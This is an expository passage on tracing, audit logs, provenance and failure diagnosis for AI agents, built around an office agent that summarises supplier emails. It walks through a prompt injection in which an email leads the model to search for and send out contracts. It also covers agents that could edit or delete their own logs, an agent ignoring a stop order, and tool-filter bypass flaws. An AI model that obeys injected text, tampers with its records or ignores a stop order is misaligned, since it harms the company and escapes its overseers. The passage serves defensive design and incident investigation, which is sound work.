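Suppose the office agent works under the five-line policy and reads emails from four suppliers. The fourth email contains the injection, and the model follows it by calling `search_files` to look for contracts. The policy check refuses that call, and the model then writes the summary and sends it. With invented token counts, the trace looks like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | What the span records |
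|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | `invoke_agent` | The whole run, from the request to the closing message |
| M1–M4 | A | `chat` | Four model calls, each requesting `read_mail`; the input grows from 2,150 to 17,450 tokens |
| P1–P4 | A | `policy_check` | Permission under line 2, four times |
| T1–T4 | A | `execute_tool read_mail` | Success, four times |
| M5 | A | `chat` | 22,550 input tokens; a request for `search_files` |
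| P5 | A | `policy_check` | Refusal under line 5 |
| M6 | A | `chat` | 22,650 input tokens; a request for `send_mail` |
| P6 | A | `policy_check` | Permission under line 3 |
| T6 | A | `execute_tool send_mail` | Success, for the call `toolu_07` |
| S | T6 | `deliver` | The mail server's own record, with its message number |
| M7 | A | `chat` | 23,100 input tokens; the closing message |

There is no T5 because the search never ran. If the developer recorded only the tools that ran, the record would look like that of an ordinary run, even though the model had followed a stranger's instruction.

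Software can add many of these spans automatically. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps an agent's methods and logs the start of each call and its completion or error. Operational records cover the agent's method calls, cognitive records cover prompts, answers and written reasoning, and contextual records cover web requests, database queries and file access. All three share trace and span identifiers, so a developer can match a prompt to the web request that followed it. The paper claims low overhead but reports no measurements. The wrappers log summaries of arguments and results, so the record of a `send_mail` call might omit the attachment's path, which someone investigating a leaked contract would need.

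### Joining the harness's record to the mail server's

Every span contains its own ID, its parent's ID and a trace ID that all the spans in the run share. Software can rebuild the tree from these even if the spans arrive out of order from different machines. A conversation ID links the run to others in the same session, such as a follow-up question the next day. The tool call's ID, `toolu_07`, links the model's request to the policy decision and the execution. The mail server's message number also appears in the headers of the delivered email, so someone with the email can find the run that sent it.

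The mail server can place its span under T6 only if the harness sends it the trace ID and T6's span ID along with the call. The web standard W3C Trace Context defines how to send these IDs, and agents can use it with MCP servers, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post by the software company TrueFoundry. The link still depends on the server, which may not produce any spans.

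If the harness doesn't pass its identifiers on to the mail server, the trace ends with whatever the mail tool returned, perhaps just "sent". A forwarding rule on the account might have copied the message to another address, or the server might have delivered it twice after a retry. The server's log would show this, but an investigator would have to match it to the trace by time and recipient, which is easy for one email but close to guesswork when hundreds of agents send mail all day.

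Recording from outside the harness leaves different gaps. Some companies route all requests to models through a gateway, a shared server that can log them. Wang of TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, says the gateway can't observe local tools, planning inside the application or calls that bypass it. For the office agent, a gateway could record the seven model calls but might miss the policy decisions.

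### OpenTelemetry's names for AI operations

Most of the operation names in the trace come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for traces and measurements. Its semantic conventions fix the names of operations and their attributes, so that one company's software can interpret another's records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and invocation of agents. In the versions from April 2026, the main attributes are:

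| Span | Normally recorded, where available | Recorded only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | Provider, agent name, ID and version, conversation ID | Input messages |
| Model call | Provider, model requested and model that answered, token counts, response ID, reason for stopping | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name, type and description, call ID, any error | Arguments and result |

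The third column matters most for investigations. By default, the span for `send_mail` contains the tool's name and the time but no recipient or attachment. If one call sent a contract to a stranger and another sent the summary to the manager, their spans would differ only in their times and identifiers. A model's output messages also contain the IDs of the tool calls it requests. Without those messages, software has to infer from timing which model call led to which tool call, which becomes unreliable when several subagents work at once.

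The April list has eight operation names, including `chat`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, but none for a policy check. A developer can add a custom span, as in the office trace, but other companies' software won't recognize `policy_check`.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry marked them as "Development" in April, and the database company Greptime (2026) found the same status in May. In June the project moved them to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* page now only directs readers there. The new repository also used the "Development" label and had no official release as of 21 August, according to TrueFoundry's Wang. Secondary accounts don't always match the official pages. For example, Business Tech Navigator lists an attribute named `gen_ai.tool.status`, which was not among the official attributes for tool calls in April. The few attributes that OpenTelemetry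 marked as stable, such as `error.type` and `server.address`, are not specific to AI.

Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, as Greptime notes, so a search that uses only the new name misses older records. OpenTelemetry also tells existing recording software to keep following the old version unless the developer asks for the new one, so two programs in the same company can use different names for the same thing at the same time. Anyone who keeps traces for years should store the version of the conventions with them.

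### Telemetry, debugging traces, audit logs and provenance

People use "logging" for several kinds of record. A company may need all of them and can produce them from the same events, but a record that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

| Record | Purpose | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance telemetry | Finding slow, failing or expensive steps | Times, errors, token counts, model and tool names |
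| Debugging trace | Reconstructing what the model received and did | The exact context at each model call, settings, tool arguments and results, and both sides of any compaction |
| Audit log | Establishing who authorised what | The user, the agent, the credential, the exact action, the policy version and rule applied, any approver and what they were shown, and the outcome |
| Provenance | Linking an output to its sources | Each source, each output, and the kind of relation between them |

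By default, OpenTelemetry records mainly performance data. If text recording is turned on and the harness keeps the history that each compaction replaces, the result is close to a debugging trace. Without that history, an investigator could tell that the agent lacked a rule when it acted, but not whether anyone had ever given it that rule.

An audit log needs less text but more information about authority. To audit P6, the company would need to know which version of the policy contained line 3, which employee started the task and which address the staff directory gave for the manager at that moment. It wouldn't need the full text of four suppliers' emails. If the call had fallen under line 4, the log would also need the name of the person who approved the call and the wording of the approval prompt.

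An audit log can be complete and accurate even when the agent's summary is false. If a prompt injection made an agent summarising emails report a late delivery as on time, every action the agent took could still be authorised. Finding the error requires provenance, which links a sentence in the summary to the email it came from.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, separates several relations that ordinary logs mix together. In the office run, the summary derives from the emails, because the model produced it by transforming them. An email supports a sentence in the summary if the email's content justifies that sentence. The call to `search_files` depends on the injected paragraph if the model would not have made the call without it. The paragraph influenced the agent but did not justify anything the agent did. The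 survey does not count time order as a relation, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

Software can record only some of these relations directly. The harness can log that M6 received all four emails, but that log links every sentence of the summary to every email. A person or another model must judge which email supports which sentence, and the survey calls the result an inferred relation. If the agent adds its own citations, the relation is only declared, and a citation may point to an email that doesn't support the claim. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against reporting one accuracy figure for a graph that mixes logged facts with judgments. CaMeL's tags provide some of this information during the run by tracking each value from its source. But a tag that links the whole summary to untrusted email doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

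### What written reasoning can establish

A debugging trace may include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. Suppose M5 contains the sentence "I will check the contracts to confirm the delivery dates." This is evidence of why the model searched, because what a model writes before a call often influences the call. It isn't proof, because the sentence is part of the model's output and nobody measured the computation that produced the call. The survey by Wang and colleagues classes such statements as declared, along with the agent's citations. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. Here, the supplier's paragraph could have prompted the search without appearing in the reasoning.

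A stronger test is to run M5 again several times without the paragraph, since its output varies. If the searches stop, the paragraph contributed to them. The test works only if the trace contains M5's full context, so a trace should keep the input as well as the reasoning.

AlSayyad and colleagues' package builds its cognitive records by extracting text that the model has placed between markers or in labelled fields. Their description of these records as capturing the "internal deliberations" of the agent's reasoning engine is therefore too strong. The text is still worth keeping because it can reveal a mistaken belief, such as that the user has already approved a message, which an investigator can check against the user's actual messages.

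### Full text, privacy and cost

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. Developers can instead put the text directly on the spans, which suits testing with harmless data, or store it separately and put only a reference on each span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where volume or privacy is a concern.

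Storing the text separately from the spans helps with privacy because the company can give different people access to each. A full trace of the office run contains a second copy of the supplier emails, which engineers who monitor response times have no reason to read. The engineers can use the spans, while only a few authorised investigators can open the text. The company can also delete the text after a month and keep the spans for longer, but it then can't rerun M5.

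A harness can also save space by storing each message once and having the spans refer to it. Each call repeats the earlier messages, so the seven calls in the office run contain 107,500 input tokens in total, while the last one alone contains 23,100. Putting the full input on every span would store more than four times as much text as necessary. The saving grows with the length of the run.

Truncating long messages is a riskier way to save space. OpenTelemetry permits it, but the stored record could omit a prompt injection at the bottom of a long email. Removing passwords and access tokens before storage is safer and more urgent, since a trace store full of working credentials would be an attractive target.

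### Sampling and missing runs

Operators of busy services often keep only a random sample of traces. A 10% sample is enough to estimate the average delay well, but it is unsuitable for an audit, which may need the trace of one particular run. If an agent leaked a contract, there is a 90% chance that the sample doesn't include that run.

Many systems decide whether to keep a trace when the run begins, before anything unusual has happened. For model calls, OpenTelemetry asks for attributes such as the operation, provider and model to be available at that point, but none of them describes what the agent will do. If the decision waits until the run ends, the operator can keep every run with an error or a refusal, which would include the office run because of P5. This rule could still miss a successful leak, which might contain neither because the mail server would accept the message.

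It is better to sample the performance details but record every policy decision and every action with an outside effect. OpenTelemetry partly supports this. Developers can attach a function that uploads the text of model calls, and OpenTelemetry says the function should run even when the sampler drops the span. The uploaded outputs would include, for example, a model's request to send an email, but the harness would still have to record whether the policy check allowed the request and whether the tool ran.

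### Keeping records beyond the agent's reach

The office agent has no tool that could edit its trace. A coding agent with a shell often could edit its own, if the harness writes the trace to a file on the same machine. Even an agent with nothing to hide could delete the logs when asked to free up disk space. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to relying on evidence of a break-in because a clever intruder can erase it, and the same objection applies to careless programs.

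AgentTrace writes to append-only files. Its own logger never changes existing records, but another program with access to the files could. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes records that are merely logged from those that are tamper-evident (later changes can be detected) or attested (certified by a trusted component). None of the descriptions of observability and provenance systems they reviewed reported tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. Their collection is selective, so some commercial products may have these protections.

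A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same one. For each record rᵢ, the software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ),

where ⊕ again means placing one text after the other. Changing the record for P5 would change its fingerprint and all the later ones. But an agent that could rewrite the whole file could also recompute the whole chain, so the harness has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere the agent can't write. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded in the first place.

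A simpler approach is to send each record immediately to a separate machine, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them. The harness should hold that credential outside the agent's sandbox. If privacy law may later require the company to delete an email, the chain can be computed from the email's fingerprint instead of its text, so deleting the text doesn't break the chain.

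The developer must also decide what happens when recording fails. In AgentTrace, such failures never stop the agent. This is sensible for performance telemetry, since few people would want a broken dashboard to halt their work. For an audit log, the harness could refuse to run `send_mail` until the log store confirms that it has saved the record. An outage in the store would then stop all outgoing mail, so a company might apply this rule only to actions that are hard to undo.

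### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this recording compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 doesn't prescribe a trace format. It specifies contents in detail only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

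These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that summarises supplier emails is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that filters job applications probably would.

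### How many organisations can audit their agents

Many organisations say they can't reconstruct what their agents did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it has an interest in finding weak controls. The answers are also self-reported, and some of the 49% might discover missing records if they had to investigate a real incident.

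Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, surveyed organisations about actual failures and found that 40% had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*). The figure was highest in finance, at 46%, though financial firms may attempt such reconstructions more often.

The same survey found that 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Keeping these logs longer or recording more text can't fix them, because they never recorded that an agent was acting. The agent needs its own identity, recorded alongside that of the employee who started the task, before it makes its first call.

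## Finding the cause of a failure from the record

Even a complete trace may not make clear why a run failed. Ordinary software often stops with an error message close to the faulty line. But an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

### A stale file and a wrong summary

Suppose the user asks the office agent to compare the suppliers' delivery dates with the company's order schedule, and the policy now allows searches in the schedules folder. The folder contains two versions of the schedule. The old one gives 20 November as the due date for a batch of valves, and the current one gives 13 November. The run goes like this:

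| Step | Tool call | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_files` | Success | The old schedule |
| 2–5 | `read_mail`, four times | Success | Four suppliers' emails, one of which promises the valves for 18 November |
| 6 | `send_mail` | Success | A summary that tells the manager the valves will arrive two days early |

The valves will actually be five days late, but the agent never opened the current schedule, so nothing in the trace contradicts its summary. Every call succeeded and complied with the policy, and the summary follows from what the model received. To find the error, an investigator needs evidence from outside the trace, such as a list of the folder's contents that day.

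Repeating the task may not reproduce the error. On a second run, the model might word its search differently and find the current schedule. Steinder and Franke (2026) explain in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that engineers debug ordinary programs by replaying them, because the same input produces the same failure. With agents, identical inputs lead to a range of behaviours, so a correct second run doesn't mean the problem is fixed.

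### The diagnostic task and how to score it

Diagnosis starts with a trace of n steps and asks whether a fault occurred, which agent or component caused it, and at which step. To make "caused" precise, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call this new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

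Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. In the office run, finding the current schedule at step 1 would have led to a correct summary, so the mistake at step 1 is the cause. The definition doesn't determine who should have prevented the error. It could be the employee who left the old file in the folder, the developer of the search tool that ranked it first, or the developer who never told the model to check a file's date.

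Suppose a judge, human or machine, examines the office run and blames the `send_mail` call at step 6. The score depends on the level of detail:

| Question | Usual measure | Result for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did a fault occur? | Share of faulty runs flagged, and share of sound runs flagged by mistake | Right |
| Which agent? | Share of runs with the right agent named | Right |
| Which component? | Share of runs with the right component named | Wrong: the mail tool instead of the file search |
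| Which step? | Share of runs with the exact step named | Wrong |
| Roughly which step? | Share of answers within a set distance | Wrong within three steps, right within five |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that high agent accuracy is easier to achieve than high step accuracy, because one agent may act many times in a run. Agent accuracy is uninformative for the office run, which has only one agent.

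### Scores on Who&When and TRAIL

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for finding the cause of a failure from the record. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so the benchmark's answers depend on judgement.

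Of the methods tested with GPT-4o as an automatic judge, reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible for the failure, with 53.5% correct. Reading the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake was best for identifying the step, but only 14.2% of the answers were correct. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do much better on the shorter runs, but they still miss the decisive step about half the time. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 126 Who&When runs from automatically designed systems, which have at most ten steps each and which a person could read in minutes. GPT-5.5 identified the exact decisive step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guesses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

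*DeFA* (2026) includes the longer runs. With step-by-step judging, three models named the exact step in 22% to 27% of all 184 cases and came within three steps in about 60%. An answer within three steps still helps an investigator with a log of 100 steps, but in a log of six steps, that range could cover the entire run.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the other early benchmark, tests whether a model can find every error in a trace, including those that didn't cause a failure. It contains 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format. 117 come from GAIA, a set of research questions, and 31 from SWE-bench, a set of software bugs. Annotators marked 841 errors and assigned each to a category. The strictest measure, joint accuracy, requires both the right span and the right category. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the SWE-bench traces.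 Length was part of the difficulty, since the SWE-bench traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens.

Two companies published higher scores in 2026 for systems they had built themselves. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) present Scale AI's Sauron, which searches the trace with small queries and checks each finding against its source. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe a framework from Deepchecks that judges each span separately and then looks for patterns across the run. Their joint scores measure different things:

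| Judge | Joint score is the share of | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace at once | marked errors that it found | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Sauron | marked errors that it found | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | reported errors that were right | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in Deepchecks' framework | reported errors that were right | 61.6% | 63.8% |

If a trace has ten marked errors and a judge reports only two, both correctly, the judge scores 20% on Sauron's measure and 100% on Deepchecks', so the table can't rank the two systems. But both comparisons show that the same model finds errors more reliably when software breaks the trace into smaller pieces.

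Finding the cause also depends on what the record contains. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave a GPT-4o judge the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. The judge never identified the exact step at fault, while always guessing the middle step would have been right in 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the others. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result should still concern companies that keep only performance data, because such a record would show nothing wrong with the office run.

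### Planting faults to test the diagnosis

Researchers who plant a fault themselves know where it is and don't need experts to agree on it. *ReCast* (2026) describes the use of this method in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. Researchers insert one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the software around the model instead of in its reasoning. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates. They ran each application on five inputs, once normally and once with each of ten faults, producing 275 traces. They then removed all evidence of the injection from the traces and asked language models to identify the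 fault and its location.

The strongest model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, put the right kind of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, when guessing would have given about 9%. It named the right component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both right in 22%. Its results varied greatly by fault. The table shows how often the right answer was among its top three guesses, out of 25 runs each:

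| Planted fault | Found |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 |
| A message between agents times out | 23 |
| A tool responds 15 seconds late | 11 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| A tool returns altered content | 4 |
| A safety check passes a request it should block | 1 |
| An oversized response fills the context | 0 |

The model did well when the trace contained an explicit error message. The stale schedule is most like the altered tool output because both look like normal results, so a judge has to know what the right content would have been to spot either problem.

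The researchers next gave some of the models a normal run of the same task for comparison. For Qwen3-14B, this raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. The comparison didn't help with the bypassed safety check, because the check also returned "pass" in the normal run. It also made altered content slightly harder to detect. A company could keep a few good runs of its common tasks for comparison. A saved run would help with the stale schedule only if it had used the current schedule.

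Better evidence about the task can make detection far easier. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs, with a fault planted in one run of each pair. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the sound ones. It had a written list of requirements for each task and could inspect both the trace and the final state of the files and accounts. Another judge that received the full trace but couldn't inspect the final state flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the sound ones. In pairs where the fault was a conflict between the agent's claims and the final state, that judge flagged the sound runs more often than the faulty ones. In the office case, a requirement such as "the due dates match the current schedule" would direct the checker to the file that the agent missed.

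Fault injection can also reveal how a small problem spreads. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, or make a tool or model call fail. It marks each planted fault in the trace, so that developers can compare the run with a normal one. The researchers added a single one-second delay to runs of 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task, and calculated

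amplification = extra running time ÷ planted delay.

In a simple system with two agents, a delay in the first model call had an average amplification of 1.05, so one second of delay added about one second to the run. In ChatDev, where a team of agents designs, writes and tests software, the average amplification was 48.1 for a delay in the first model call and 59.2 for a delayed message between agents. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very slow runs raised the averages.

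Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the delay cascading through later steps. Some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation, since a one-second pause doesn't change the text any model receives, and ChatDev's runs can differ in length anyway. Comparing normal runs with one another would show how much of the difference the delay caused.

### Replay and counterfactual tests

Reading a trace can suggest a cause, but testing the suggestion requires running the agent again. For the stale schedule, an investigator would:

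1. restore the files and the agent's context to their state just before step 1;
2. continue the run ten times with the old schedule;
3. restore everything again and continue ten times with the current schedule;
4. compare how often the summary is wrong.

If the summary is wrong in nine of the first ten runs and one of the second ten, the old schedule raised the failure rate by about 80 percentage points. One run of each kind could mislead, because the agent sometimes fails with the right file or succeeds with the wrong one. The harness also has to replace `send_mail` with a stand-in so that the runs don't send the manager 20 more summaries.

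Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should change that thing and rerun the agent to see whether it still fails, or use a method that others have validated with such tests. A judge who only reads the finished log can't tell a cause from something that happened to occur in the same run. Many published methods define a cause by what would have happened after a correction, but have a model guess the outcome without making the correction.

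Besides swapping in the right schedule, the investigator could replace the old one with an unrelated file of the same length, to test whether the content mattered or just the extra text. The investigator could also insert the old schedule into a run that had succeeded, to see whether it makes that run fail, or keep the words and change their apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim openly when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own reasoning.

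A replay is useful only if it restores the original conditions, and a saved copy can look complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points. Tools in the task failed at random, and a fixed script took the place of a model. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the originals, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed at a 20% failure rate. The copies lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

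All the copies made the same error, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unchanged replay with the original run, and they found no measured and reported agreement rate for any existing replay method. But the final task scores were the same in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how often a poor replay would identify the wrong cause. An exact match may be impossible with commercial models accessed over the internet, in which case the investigator has to compare failure rates over many runs.

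Replay is harder if the error has already changed something outside the context. Suppose the agent had copied the old schedule over the current one. Correcting only the text in the context would leave the model with a history that doesn't match the files, so the investigator would have to start from a copy of the files made before the overwrite.

There can also be more than one possible fix after a successful test. If showing each file's date in the search results also prevents the wrong summary, the company can add the dates, delete the old schedule or do both. Deleting the schedule fixes this case, but adding dates would also help with other outdated files.

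### When an alert comes too late

An investigator working after the run has the complete trace, usually knows the outcome, and can take hours. A monitor that sends alerts during the run has only the steps so far and must be fast enough for someone to act.

Zhao and colleagues tested early warnings on partial traces, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of failed and successful runs. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, even with the complete trace. On 376 coding runs, a simple model that used only the amount of activity so far scored 0.794 after a quarter of the run. But the model could infer a run's total length from the activity in its first quarter, and failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter. A live monitor wouldn't know the total length. Zhao and colleagues caution that a good score a quarter of the way through a run doesn't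 amount to an alarm at a known time.

Whether an alert can prevent harm depends on three delays: the time to detect the problem, the time to decide what to do, and the time to stop the agent. Let L be the time between the first detectable sign and the harm. The alert prevents the harm only if

detection + decision + stopping < L.

Suppose a monitor notices the stale schedule 30 seconds after step 1, the user takes a minute to decide, and the harness needs one second to stop the agent. The agent then stops 91 seconds after step 1, which is too late if it emails its summary at 70 seconds. An automatic stop would happen at 31 seconds, before the email is sent. But the email does little harm until the manager relies on it, and if that happens two hours later, the user can easily send a correction first.

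A monitor has much less time to stop a deletion. In the planted-fault test, Sauron averaged 30 seconds per run, and the fastest judge with the full trace took 14 seconds. Both were grading finished runs, but a monitor that slow could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. A late alert can still limit harm that builds up over time. An agent that deletes two emails a second would delete 182 in the 91 seconds above, and more if it ignored the order to stop, as OpenClaw did.

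False alarms slow the decision to stop a run, because a user who knows that many alerts are false will want to investigate first. Suppose a monitor matches Sauron's rates, flagging 97% of faulty runs and 2% of sound ones, and 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty. It would flag 97 faulty runs and 198 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be false. Stopping every flagged run automatically would interrupt about twice as many sound runs as faulty ones.

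The harness can avoid the race by holding a call until the check finishes. A 30-second wait is a minor delay before an email or a database deletion, but the same wait before each of 300 shell commands would add two and a half hours. It therefore makes sense to hold only the few calls that nobody can undo and rely on alerts for the rest.

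## One task with each control missing in turn

Suppose the office agent summarises supplier emails again. The user asks it to send the summary to the manager and adds, "Leave out the prices, because my manager forwards these summaries to all four suppliers." The second supplier's email contains the injection, which tells any AI assistant to find the company's contracts and email them to an outside address. Each thread is about 15,000 tokens long, so the harness has to compact the context once before the agent writes its summary.

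The company has all three controls. The five-line policy checks every call. The harness pins the user's instruction about prices and re-inserts it after compaction. A trace on a separate machine stores every model call in full, every policy decision, and the history that compaction replaced.

### Four runs of the office task

With all three controls sound, the run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the first two suppliers' emails, which line 2 of the policy allows.
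2. The model follows the injection and calls `search_files`. Line 5 refuses the call.
3. The agent reads the other two emails. The harness compacts the context and re-inserts the rule about prices.
4. The agent writes a summary without prices and sends it to the manager, which line 3 allows.

The run does no harm, and because the trace records the refusal, the company can warn the second supplier that someone may have broken into its mail account.

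In the second run, permissions are weak. The company has put its rule about contracts in the system prompt but has no policy check. The model follows the injection, `search_files` finds the current contract, and `send_mail` delivers it to the attacker. The agent then reads the remaining emails and sends the manager a correct summary. Context management kept both rules in the model's context throughout, but this could only make the leak less likely. The trace shows which contract was sent, when, and which paragraph prompted the leak. The company can use the trace to warn the other party to the contract and to search other runs for the attacker's address, but it can't get the contract back.

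In the third run, context management is weak. The policy blocks the search, as in the first run, but compaction drops the instruction about prices and nothing restores it. The agent sends a summary with every supplier's prices. Line 3 allows the email because it goes to the manager and has no attachments, and the manager forwards it to all four suppliers. Afterwards, an investigator can find the instruction in the old history, see that the compacted version lacks it, and fix the harness, but the suppliers still know each other's prices.

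Even a rule that stays in the context may not prevent this kind of leak. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested five DeepSeek and Claude configurations that had to prepare a product offer from a customer's profile. The profile gave the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and a memo from an untrusted source claimed that the offer required them. The policy explicitly restricted the use of these facts in 90 sessions, but the models still put some of them in the tool call in 40 of those sessions. With the strictest wording, they did so in 8 of 30 sessions, and all 8 involved Claude models. Each configuration had only six sessions with that wording, so the comparison between models is weak. A permission that covers only the tool would have allowed all of these calls. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that checks each field's purpose and destination.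 This is easier with labelled fields than with an email, where a price can appear in any sentence.

In the fourth run, observability is weak. The company keeps one trace in ten, and each contains only the names and times of completed tool calls. No contract or price leaves the company, so the run looks as good as the first. But nobody learns of the refused search or warns the second supplier, and the attacker can try again on another company's agent. A month later, a supplier complains that a competitor knows the terms of its contract. The agent didn't leak them, but the company can't show that. It also can't tell if someone later loosens the policy by mistake.

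| Weak control | Harm | What the other two controls did | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | |
| Permissions | A contract reaches an attacker | Kept the rules in the context; recorded the leak | Stop the email or retrieve the contract |
| Context management | Suppliers learn each other's prices | Refused the file search; recorded the lost instruction | Recognise that the summary broke a rule |
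| Observability | The attack goes unnoticed, and the company can't answer a complaint | Prevented both leaks | Show that they had prevented them |

### A permitted email to the wrong manager

A run can also go wrong when all three controls work. Suppose the user got a new manager on Monday, but the staff directory still lists the old one. The agent looks up the address, writes an accurate summary without prices, and sends it to the former manager, so the new manager doesn't hear about a late delivery. The call satisfies line 3 because the address matches the directory. The model had all the information the company's systems could provide, and the trace records every step correctly.

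As with the outdated order schedule, every call succeeds, and the first sign of trouble may be the new manager asking where the summary is. The error is then quick to explain because the trace contains the directory entry and the time of the lookup. With a confirmation prompt showing the recipient's name, the user would probably have caught the error earlier, since they know who the manager is. The company would have to decide whether that is worth an extra click every week.

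### Hidden tools that still run

Some mechanisms affect two of the three questions, and a developer can mistake an answer to one for an answer to both. The most common example is the list of tools, which determines which tools the model knows about but not necessarily which ones it can use.

*CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes an MCP server for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. The server had three settings for restricting its tools, including one meant to allow only reading. These settings removed tools from the list sent to agents, but the server still ran any tool that a caller named. A prompt injection could have given an agent the name of a hidden tool. OSV calls the control "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 3.6.0 fixed it.

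OpenClaw had a related problem. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), it could add some bundled tools after filtering the agent's tools, so the bundled tools stayed available even if the operator's policies, including those for subagents, denied them.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that the harness keep a closed list of permitted tools for each server and check it on every call, regardless of which tools the server advertises. If an injection makes the model request `gmail.deleteAllMessages` from a server whose list contains only `gmail.search`, the harness refuses the call and logs the attempt before anything reaches the network.

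The opposite mismatch, showing the agent a tool it may not use, is safer but wasteful. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 agent systems on customer-management tasks. In 57.4% of 2,176 runs, the agent had at least one tool that the task restricted by name. In one task about an appointment, 13 of the 16 systems tried a forbidden operation, and the server rejected all 19 attempts.

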